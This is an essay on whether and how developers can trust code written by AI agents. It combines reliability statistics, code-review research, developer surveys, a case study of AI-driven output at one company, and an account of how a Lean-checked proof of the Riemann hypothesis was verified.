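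An explanation can also expose a weakness that the record conceals. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes a well-known classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such a program could have an excellent record on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies on grass, but anyone who learned that it relied on the snow would expect it to mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. This is a reason to want explanations, but it does not make them necessary, since a varied enough set of test pictures would reveal the same fault. Baron similarly says that explanations help people rely on a system but are not strictly required.

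In another of Baron's examples, a government office tells a woman that she owes a large debt because a computer calculated it. To contest the decision, she needs the reasons for it, however accurate the program is. This is a claim about what the office owes her, and it would hold even if the figure were right.

Two other philosophers require more than Baron does. Duede, who thinks past successes alone are not enough, would reject Baron's argument. Pritchard argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI is an unsafe source, so trusting it is not a route to knowledge. In epistemology, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, which is different from being probably true. Before a lottery draw, for example, a ticket holder can be almost certain that her ticket will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it, because she could so easily be wrong. Pritchard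 may be right about knowledge, but good odds are often enough for a developer deciding whether to accept a change.

### What 300 clean results prove

A clean record limits how bad those odds can be. Suppose a developer has accepted n endpoints from an agent, and none has failed. Assume that each had the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. Each endpoint then works with probability 1 − p, so all n work with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

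The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean results, the bound is 1%. The rule's bound is a little too high for short records. After ten clean results it is 30%, but the exact figure is 26%.

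The bound means that if the agent's failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 300 endpoints would have no failures. The true rate may be far lower. For a best guess, she could use Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every failure rate was equally likely at the start. After n endpoints with no failures, the rule puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2), or one in 302 here.

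If the developer accepts 50 more endpoints a month, a 1% failure rate would mean an average of one failure every two months and about a 40% chance of at least one in the first month. Laplace's figure would mean an average of one every six months. She should use Laplace's figure to estimate what will probably happen and the 1% rate to decide what she has to be prepared for.

Very low failure rates take a long time to establish this way. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, she needs 3,000 clean results, which will take another four and a half years at 50 a month. A bound of one in ten thousand would take almost 50 years, and no model stays in service that long.

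One failure in 300 raises the bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, a smaller change than people tend to expect. Everett and colleagues report that people's trust in an algorithm falls quickly when they see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. This would be an overreaction if the mistake were evidence only about the failure rate.

### Failures that nobody notices

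The calculation so far assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share q of them, the probability that an endpoint fails and somebody finds out is pq. A clean record then limits pq rather than p, so pq ≈ 3/n at the bound, and

p ≈ 3/(nq)

If only one failure in five is noticed, the bound for 300 results is 3/(300 × 0.2), or 5%. At that rate, about a dozen of the 300 endpoints would already contain an undetected fault, and the next 50 would add two or three failures.

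| Results with no known failure | Upper bound if people notice every failure | Upper bound if people notice one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 3% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The developer rarely knows q, and it is likely to be lowest for some of the worst faults, such as security holes. When nq is below 3, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so she can conclude nothing from the record.

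People have the same problem when judging one another's work. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. A long career can look like a good track record when few patients can tell whether a diagnosis was right.

The developer can do better by closely examining a random sample, if she has the resources. Sixty endpoints, examined carefully enough to catch every fault, would give a bound of 3/60, or 5%, which is the same bound she gets from 300 endpoints when people notice only a fifth of the failures.

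### New tasks and new wordings

The formula applies only if the next result resembles the earlier ones. Durán's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a software module from Ariane 4. The module had worked on the earlier rocket and in tests for the new one. It had to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5's flight path produced a larger number, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Ariane 4's safe flights, however many there were, had not tested the module on values this large.

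Humphreys thinks rare but grave errors can refute a claim of reliability by themselves. Suppose a face recognition program with a flawless history places one innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys would no longer judge the program reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability was missing, incorrect or inadequate. In the Ariane 5 case, for example, formal verification of the module would have caught the overflow.

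It seems better to say that the program is as reliable as before and that its errors do more harm than anyone had expected. Humphreys is right, though, that a bizarre mistake can be evidence that a system works differently from how its users supposed, in which case its successes on other tasks are weaker evidence that it is reliable.

Users also have to decide which earlier results resemble the next one. Suppose ten of the developer's 300 endpoints handled permissions. Her bound is 1% for endpoints in general but 26% for those that handle permissions, because she has only ten results for them. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. The process that produces a belief can be described more or less broadly, and each description may give a different success rate. There is no formula for choosing the right description, so the developer has to judge which differences between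 tasks affect the agent's chance of getting them right.

For language models, even a change of wording can be such a difference. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes tests of 21 models on reworded versions of standard questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model scored 93.8%, but it failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It also correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of the questions it had originally missed.

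### Right once and right every time

A record usually contains one attempt at each task, so it doesn't show whether the system would succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

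On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the problems correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve these problems but did not do so every time.

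Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. People forget this when they see a score of 97% and build something that has to work every time.

The figures are not error rates for ordinary use, because the test included a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts in an earlier trial. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test is weak evidence about coding agents. But it does affect what a developer should count as a success. An agent that has produced one correct endpoint from one request has succeeded once, with one wording, and the developer may be about to send it similar requests every day.

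### Changed models and shared mistakes

Willison's record of 4.6 was little guide to 4.7, although both were versions of Claude. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) counts a retrained model as the same system if it performs the same function, falls under the same trustworthiness criteria and keeps a compatible level of trustworthiness. This may suit a regulator who has to decide what a licence covers. It is less help to a user who wants to apply an old record to a new model, because she must test the new model before she can tell whether it counts as the same system.

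She cannot assume that a better model is better at her task. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception despite its stronger overall results. An old version's record is still some evidence about a new one, particularly if the company changed little, but she cannot simply carry over the count of 300.

Failures may also be correlated. Suppose the agent wrote the 300 endpoints in 30 groups of ten, copying each group from one pattern. If a flaw in a pattern spoils all ten copies, the developer has only 30 independent results, and her bound rises from 1% to 10%.

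Shared mistakes also weaken the evidence from having a second model check the first. If two models each miss 1% of faults independently, both will miss one fault in 10,000. If they miss faults for the same reasons, the figure could be close to one in 100. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found considerable overlap of this kind in visual reasoning. On tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench*, no model solved more than half of the counting questions given to every model. Both studies concern pictures, and the overlap may be smaller for code.

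Even a record that meets all the assumptions can mislead if someone chose it after seeing the results. If 20 developers each accept 300 results from agents that fail 1% of the time, we should expect one of them to see no failures, and she is probably the one who recommends her agent to the others, though it fails as often as theirs.

### Does trust add anything to reliability?

Critics object that this view erases the distinction between trust and mere reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, risk-assessment theories make no attempt to draw it. Kant's neighbours had years of evidence that he would walk past at the usual hour, so on the performance view they trusted him to do so in the same sense that a friend trusts him to keep an appointment. If he stays in bed, then on this view both the neighbours and the friend have made a reasonable prediction that turned out wrong,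 which doesn't explain why only the friend may complain.

Its defenders can accept this but deny that it matters for deciding what to believe. Suppose a developer has two pieces of code, one from a conscientious colleague and one from an agent, and all her evidence gives them the same chance of being wrong. It would be odd for her to be more confident in the colleague's code because the colleague wishes her well. Goodwill is normally evidence of good work, since a colleague who cares about the customers may take extra trouble over permissions and say when she is unsure. Similarly, someone who has made a commitment has a reason to keep it. But these facts support the developer's belief by making the code more likely to be right, and the performance view already counts anything that does that.

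Durán and Pozzi draw a distinction that fits this reply, although they do not hold the performance view. They treat the scientific validity of a system's outputs as a matter of reliance, and moral motives as belonging to the "extra factor" that trust requires.

Koskinen's argument in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* makes the two questions harder to separate. Koskinen explains that most accounts of scientific knowledge require the colleagues scientists depend on to be able to answer for what they do. An opaque AI application cannot, so scientists who depend on one lack something that those accounts treat as necessary. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people, but argues that scientists can take responsibility for what an opaque system produces, and points to similarities between its opacity and that of human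 minds.

Accountability probably does make published science more reliable, because people who have to answer for a result have a reason to test it and to admit its weaknesses. Readers can therefore treat accountability as evidence of good performance. But if an unaccountable source had an equally good record on the same kind of problem, under equally rigorous tests, it is hard to see why readers should believe the accountable source more. That condition is hard to meet, though. New and rare tasks have hardly any record to compare, so a person's motives may be the best evidence available. The person-only view seems most plausible in these cases, even to someone who cares only about getting the right answer.

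People also want more from a source than accuracy. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. They note that many people distrust autonomous weapons even where the weapons might outperform soldiers. A defender of the performance view could count not deceiving anyone, or not killing without human judgement, as good performance. But then "performance" covers everything we might care about, and somebody has to decide what to measure.

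The reply about belief also does not address Willison's guilt. Even if he knew the exact failure rate, he would still have to ask whether it is responsible to give his users code he has not read.

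## Code written by a colleague and code written by a machine

On the performance view, a developer should be equally confident in two pieces of code that are equally likely to be wrong, whoever wrote them. She rarely knows how likely that is, so for a colleague's code she estimates it from the code itself and what she knows about the colleague. She usually does this during code review, when someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it.

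### How code review works

A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits her own copy, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add her change to the shared version. She includes a short description of what the change does and why. After some automated checks, a reviewer opens a "diff", which shows the lines she removed and added and a little of the surrounding code. He comments on particular lines, and she answers him or revises the code. When he is satisfied, he approves the request, and one of them merges the change into the shared version.

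Reviewers often approve changes without running them, and the diff shows only the files that the author changed. Reviewers can therefore see much more easily that a name is confusing than that the change breaks something elsewhere.

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird published a study of code review at Microsoft in 2013. Managers and programmers told them that the main purpose of review was to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the two researchers classified concerned a defect, usually a small logic error. Twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviewers had most trouble understanding what a change was for, and those who already knew the files gave more useful comments.

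In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described code review at Google, using records of nine million changes. Google introduced review to make engineers write code that other people could understand. The median change altered about 24 lines, and most changes had a single reviewer.

Review can also miss serious faults. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application, and none found all the known ones. Still, review seems to help when reviewers take an active part. In 2014, Shane McIntosh and colleagues compared components of three open-source projects and estimated that those where many changes went unreviewed had up to two extra defects after release, while those where reviewers hardly took part had up to five. The comparison does not prove that discussion prevented the defects, since a rushed team may skip discussion and also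 write worse code. A colleague's approval is decent evidence that someone else could follow the code, but it does little to show that the code has no security holes.

### How reviewers use what they know about the author

Sadowski and colleagues found that engineers who had joined Google within the past year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as others. Newcomers may write worse code, or reviewers may look harder at it, and the number of comments doesn't show which. Some programmers admit to looking harder. In an online discussion of *LLM code generation may lead to an erosion of trust*, an essay from June 2025, one participant said that every team they had worked in considered who had written the code, and that they expected an intern to get a different review from a veteran who rarely makes mistakes. Another listed what raises their confidence in a contributor, including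 a well-explained change, good earlier work, and a habit of fixing bugs before adding features.

Reviewing an intern's code more closely than a veteran's is a sensible way to use limited attention. If one in ten of the intern's changes has a fault and one in a hundred of the veteran's does, a reviewer who reads both equally well will find ten times as many faults per change in the intern's code.

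### Code that nobody in the company has read

Companies use far more code by strangers than they could review, and hardly any company reads that code before using it. Synopsys, which then sold tools for scanning software, examined 1,067 commercial codebases for a 2024 report and found that 77% of the code in them was open source.

In *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019), Russ Cox, who led work on the Go programming language at Google, described how programmers came to rely on dependencies, which are pieces of code that a program needs and somebody else wrote. Programmers once had to find and install each dependency by hand, so they mostly reused large libraries that were worth the trouble. Dependency managers made it worthwhile to publish and reuse even tiny packages, because a single command could fetch a package and all of its own dependencies. One of Cox's examples was an eight-line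 package that almost a thousand other published packages depended on.

Cox points out that a company would interview a programmer and check her references before hiring her, but may adopt a stranger's package without similar checks. He estimates the risk by multiplying the cost of each possible bad outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The total may be close to zero for a hobby project, but it can be large for a company's main product. He suggests that developers look at a package's design, its tests, how quickly its maintainers fix bugs and how many other people use it, but he does not ask them to read every line. Most of these are signs of a careful author or a good record, so they help only if the people behind the package are honest.

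XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer had maintained it for years and was struggling to keep up. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements and gradually took over much of the work. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same people, complained about delays and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a hidden back door that could have let its makers into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a month later after noticing that logging in to a test machine took about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

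Jia Tan was a good contributor by the signs reviewers ordinarily use, with a long record of useful work. But past work is a guide to future work only if the two are alike, and Jia Tan could choose when they would stop being alike. Reputation also restrains people only if losing it would hurt them, and whoever was using the invented name could abandon it. The case illustrates what the person-only view means by trust, since Jia Tan betrayed the volunteer who had accepted the help.

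Some programmers now also leave their own organisation's new code unread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Its analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that reviewers were writing fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew, and far fewer on code from automated accounts.

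### What reviewers lose when a machine writes the code

In the June 2025 essay, acedTrex thinks generated code does most damage where people don't know one another well, as in a very large company or an open-source project. Reviewers in these settings used to guess from a patch what kind of programmer had sent it, and could go quickly over work that showed care. That guess is no longer reliable with generated code, so they have to examine everything closely, which acedTrex calls exhausting and slow. The problem is much smaller for a competent team whose members already know one another.

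If everyone uses agents, a tidy change may be almost no evidence that its author was careful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of a project's contributors are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones send tidy changes with tests and a clear explanation. A reviewer who sees a tidy change can be 80% sure that its author was careful. Once everyone uses agents, the figures might rise to 95% and 90%. She can then be only 51% sure, compared with 50% before she looked at the change, even though the average change may well be tidier than it used to be.

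It has also become harder to tell whether the author understands the change. Terrible Software's *AI Is Breaking This Thing We Call Trust*, a blog post from September 2026, describes how its writer used to begin a review by asking whether the change was good. Now the writer often begins by asking whether the author understands it, because an agent can produce the code, the explanation and even the replies to a reviewer's questions. The writer admits to having once accepted a fix from an AI tool without working out whether it was right. The fix was right, but a colleague who assumed the writer had checked it with the usual care would have been mistaken.

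Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library's concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. This loss also matters after the review, because someone has to repair the code when it fails.

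Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test for understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This would restore a sign of understanding that is hard to fake, though a person can understand a program well and still miss its bugs.

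Reputation is more complicated than effort or understanding, because an agent has none to lose but a developer who submits its code under her own name does. People disagree about what she vouches for by submitting it. According to acedTrex, some contributors now answer questions by saying that they don't know and the model told them to do it, as if that excused them. Terrible Software argues that a person's name on a piece of work should mean that they understand it and stand behind it, and that people should say openly when they have not verified something. On Hawley's account, this is a proposal about which commitment a contributor makes, and teams could settle it with a rule. A rule would not help if an agent opened the pull request and another program approved it, because no person would have vouched for the change.

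### Judging the code as it stands

Other programmers think none of this should matter. In the discussion of the essay, a participant called stavros had learned to trust good programmers because their code worked, and would equally trust anyone who used a model to produce bug-free code. Another participant advised reviewers to judge the code and forget about the developer.

They can point out that it was never safe to assume human code was correct. The writer at Terrible Software concedes that engineers copied answers from websites for years without understanding them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* quotes Ken Thompson's warning from his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". In March 2025, Willison said that good names and convincing comments in generated code can make a reader too confident in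 it, but his remedy was to run the code and see it work, as he would with a colleague's.

Judging code by its author can also be unfair. In 2017, Josh Terrell and colleagues studied pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among people new to a project, owners accepted about 72% of women's requests when their profiles did not reveal their gender and about 63% when they did. Men's acceptance rate fell too, but by less. Google later tried hiding authors' names from reviewers, but the reviewers could often guess them.

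Reviewers who judge code only as it stands cannot see everything that is wrong with it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody can validate every line or test every edge case, so anyone who needs high quality also has to verify the process, which is why aircraft have maintenance logs.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all serious faults, and she finds nothing wrong with either of two changes. One comes from a source whose changes have a serious fault 2% of the time, and the other from a source with a rate of 10%. After her review, the chance that a serious fault remains is about 1% for the first change and 5% for the second. She would be wrong to treat them alike, even though she read both with the same care.

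If the machine is the better source, the same calculation means she should be more confident in its code than in her colleague's. So the author matters as evidence, but being human is not a qualification in itself. Stavros could accept this, since a reputation for working code is also a record. The remaining dispute is over how much a programmer's old record should count once she starts using agents. It is still evidence that she can recognize good code, and an experienced developer is probably better at rejecting an agent's mistakes. But if she has stopped reading the agent's code, her record is mostly of work she no longer does.

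### Agents and compilers

Programmers already rely on machine-written code when they use a compiler, and few of them ever look at the instructions it produces. When IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, many programmers doubted that its output could run as fast as code they wrote by hand, and they adopted it once they saw that it was fast enough. Perhaps reading an agent's code will come to seem as old-fashioned as reading a compiler's output does now.

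In *trust llms as compilers*, Mechanical Orchard, a company that sells AI tools for modernising old mainframe software, considers treating a model as a compiler, a guide or an eager but inexperienced intern.

Compilers do make mistakes. Xuejun Yang and colleagues spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers and in 2011 reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code, without warning, for some valid program. Programmers rely on compilers because such bugs rarely affect them, and an agent could in principle become as reliable.

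The comparison between a coding agent and a compiler fails mainly because a compiler starts from something exact. The rules of a programming language define what a valid program means, except in some cases they deliberately leave open, so it is usually clear whether the compiler translated it correctly. A request in English is much less exact. A developer who asks for a page that lists a customer's orders hasn't said whether to include cancelled ones or who may see the page. The agent has to fill these gaps, and its code can run without errors while doing something she did not want.

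A popular compiler has an enormous number of users, and when one of them finds a bug, the maintainers can fix it for everyone. An agent may write a new program, and the developer who requested it could be the only person who ever tests it. The agent also has many users, and she can learn from their experience how often it fails at various tasks, but little about the faults in this program.

Determinism, which people often cite as a difference between compilers and agents, matters less than it seems. A compiler gives the same output for the same input, whereas an agent may write a different program each time. But even if a company made an agent repeat itself exactly, a developer still could not predict how a small change in her request would alter the result. With a compiler, she can use the rules of the language to predict the effect of a small change to her program.

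Developers who use a compiler keep the source code, which they edit and recompile, whereas those who use an agent usually keep the generated code and discard the request. Later changes then build on code that nobody may have read. Teams could instead maintain a detailed specification and have agents regenerate the program from it, but a specification precise enough to determine what the program does in every case would be much like a program.

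The comparison works best for translating code. If an agent rewrites an old mainframe program in a modern language, the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same data. One participant in the essay's discussion described a 30-year-old program that read faxed documents using about two hundred fixed coordinates. When the documents' layout changed, an AI tool corrected the coordinates in about 30 seconds, and anyone could see whether they were right.

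### What developers say about trusting AI output

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys developers every year. Its *Developer Survey 2025* asked how much they trusted the accuracy of output from AI tools. The *Developer Survey 2026* dropped the word "accuracy" from the question and offered different answer options.

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
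| 2025 | Highly trust | 3.1% |
| 2025 | Somewhat trust | 29.6% |
| 2025 | Somewhat distrust | 26.1% |
| 2025 | Highly distrust | 19.6% |
| 2026 | Trust it when easy to verify | 48.0% |
| 2026 | Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| 2026 | Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| 2026 | Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| 2026 | Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
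| 2026 | Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of developers had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures are not comparable, because a developer who somewhat distrusted AI output in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can easily verify it, and so count towards the 87% without having changed her mind. Opinion may well have improved, since the share with a favourable attitude to AI tools rose from 60% to 62%, but the trust figures don't show by how much. The respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data notes that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

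The word "trust" in these answers could have any of the four meanings philosophers give it. The 2025 question about accuracy is closest to the performance view. The most popular answer in 2026 doesn't fit Nguyen's view well, because someone who verifies each result has not stopped questioning it. A respondent who believes that only people can be trusted might say she does not trust AI and still rely on it all day. Another respondent might be thinking of the company that made the tool.

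According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. So developers seem to rely on AI most where they could spot a mistake themselves. Employers' rules may also explain part of the gap.

TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports on a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. It also found that 61% said such code often looks correct when it isn't, and 38% said it takes longer to check than a colleague's.

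Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* adds that the survey had 1,149 respondents and that the 48% are those who "fully agree" that they always check. The other 52% may therefore include people who nearly always do. Sonar recruited some respondents from its own user community, who may care about checking more than most developers do. The finding that 96% do not fully trust AI code to be correct sounds worse than it is, because few developers would fully trust any code, and the reported results include no matching figure for code written by people. The survey's comparison of how long AI and human code take to check is more informative.

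A larger survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, supports the point about time. According to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code and other output, and 46% felt less ownership of their code. The lower sense of ownership is consistent with Terrible Software's worry that a name on a change no longer means what it did, although feeling less ownership of code is different from refusing to answer for it.

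### A company that doubled its output

How developers handle AI-written code may be better evidence than what they say about it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

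The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. compared developers with themselves before they used AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI accounted for an increase of about 46%. They found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

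The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Given the rise in volume, that means about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half were approved without comment throughout the period.

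Among changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those with the AI label were just as likely as the others to get a human review, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first review to being merged. Reviewers may have been warier of them, or the changes may have been harder to follow.

Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when people stop reading code. However, the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and the gains were small in its older code, so other companies may fare worse.

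None of these numbers measures trust directly. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* criticises researchers who treat accepting a tool's output as trusting it, because people also accept output under time pressure. A reviewer might approve a request without comment because they have stopped questioning the agent, because they have good evidence that it works well, or because they have many more requests to get through.

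A steady share of reverts does not show that the code is as good as before. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and thinks reverting is the best fix, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer of its faults. If faults became 50% more common while the share that led to a revert fell by a third, the share of reverts would not change.

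## What remains to be trusted after a result has been checked

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people read a smaller share of the code and programs checked a larger share. A program can check some kinds of result far more thoroughly than any person could. The best example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. No person has read all of it, but the community that develops the proof-checking software certified it as correct a day after it appeared.

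### A proof of 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it only as files in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it, with no accompanying paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the 175,187 files contain about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments.

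Nobody, including Alpöge, could vouch for the proof by having followed it from beginning to end. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge later called his first figure, more than 250,000, a joke. Mint (2026) quotes his admission that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

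### What people checked

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and its maintainers review what goes into it.

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are known zeros. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the statement has to exclude that point. Experts had vetted this wording long before Claude wrote the proof, so nobody could have chosen it to make the proof easier.

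Dozens of people then compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof, a plain record of definitions and logical steps. To check that Alpöge's final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not something else with that name, the community wrote Mathlib's statement in a separate file. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers also tested whether each step in the exported proof followed from earlier ones by Lean's rules. They used the export because code in the original files could have interfered with the checking.

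A proof also rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean users can add any axiom, including a false one, or write "sorry" to skip a step. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends having Lean list the axioms a theorem uses and accepting only three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat related objects as equal once it has grouped them together.

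Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that the theorems use only these three axioms. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 files, and that a second checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Maier records that some of the longest runs were still going on the morning of 22 November. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

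Someone who knows all this still relies on several things:

| What people checked | What a reader still relies on |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean | The people who read Mathlib's definitions, including its definition of zeta |
| The proof uses only three standard axioms | Those axioms not contradicting one another |
| Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's statement | The programs that compared them |
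| Every inference follows Lean's rules | The checkers, the compilers that translated them and the computers that ran them |

A reader who doesn't run any of the checks herself also has to trust that Rubinstein and the others reported their results honestly. Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company that produced the proof, but he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

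Repeating a check of this size takes more than a laptop. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes that Anthropic asked him to look at an earlier Lean proof, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He could then compile the proof, but he was using a computer supplied by the company whose work he was checking.

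### How a small checker helps

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A person or a model writes a proof in a compact form, often using tactics, which are programs that search for the detailed steps. Lean expands this into a long expression that contains every step. A small program called the kernel then checks the expression against fixed rules. One rule permits the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". If a buggy tactic or a model produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof.

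Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, likewise says in his slides *Lean* that people need to trust only the small kernel. A reader then has to rely on several thousand lines of code, which many people have studied, instead of 17 million. Everyone's proofs go through the same kernel, so evidence about it accumulates in a way that evidence about one new proof cannot.

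Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that using one computer program to check another is circular. It would be circular if Claude and the kernel tended to make the same mistakes. But Claude is a statistical model that can produce a plausible step that doesn't follow, while the kernel applies rules mechanically, regardless of how plausible a step looks.

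Relying on the kernel alone also assumes that nothing else can tamper with it. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking a Lean proof about error-correcting codes, warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the proof's own files can compromise the verification. The checkers avoided this with the Riemann proof by working on the export.

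### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel can also be wrong. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed two bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways.

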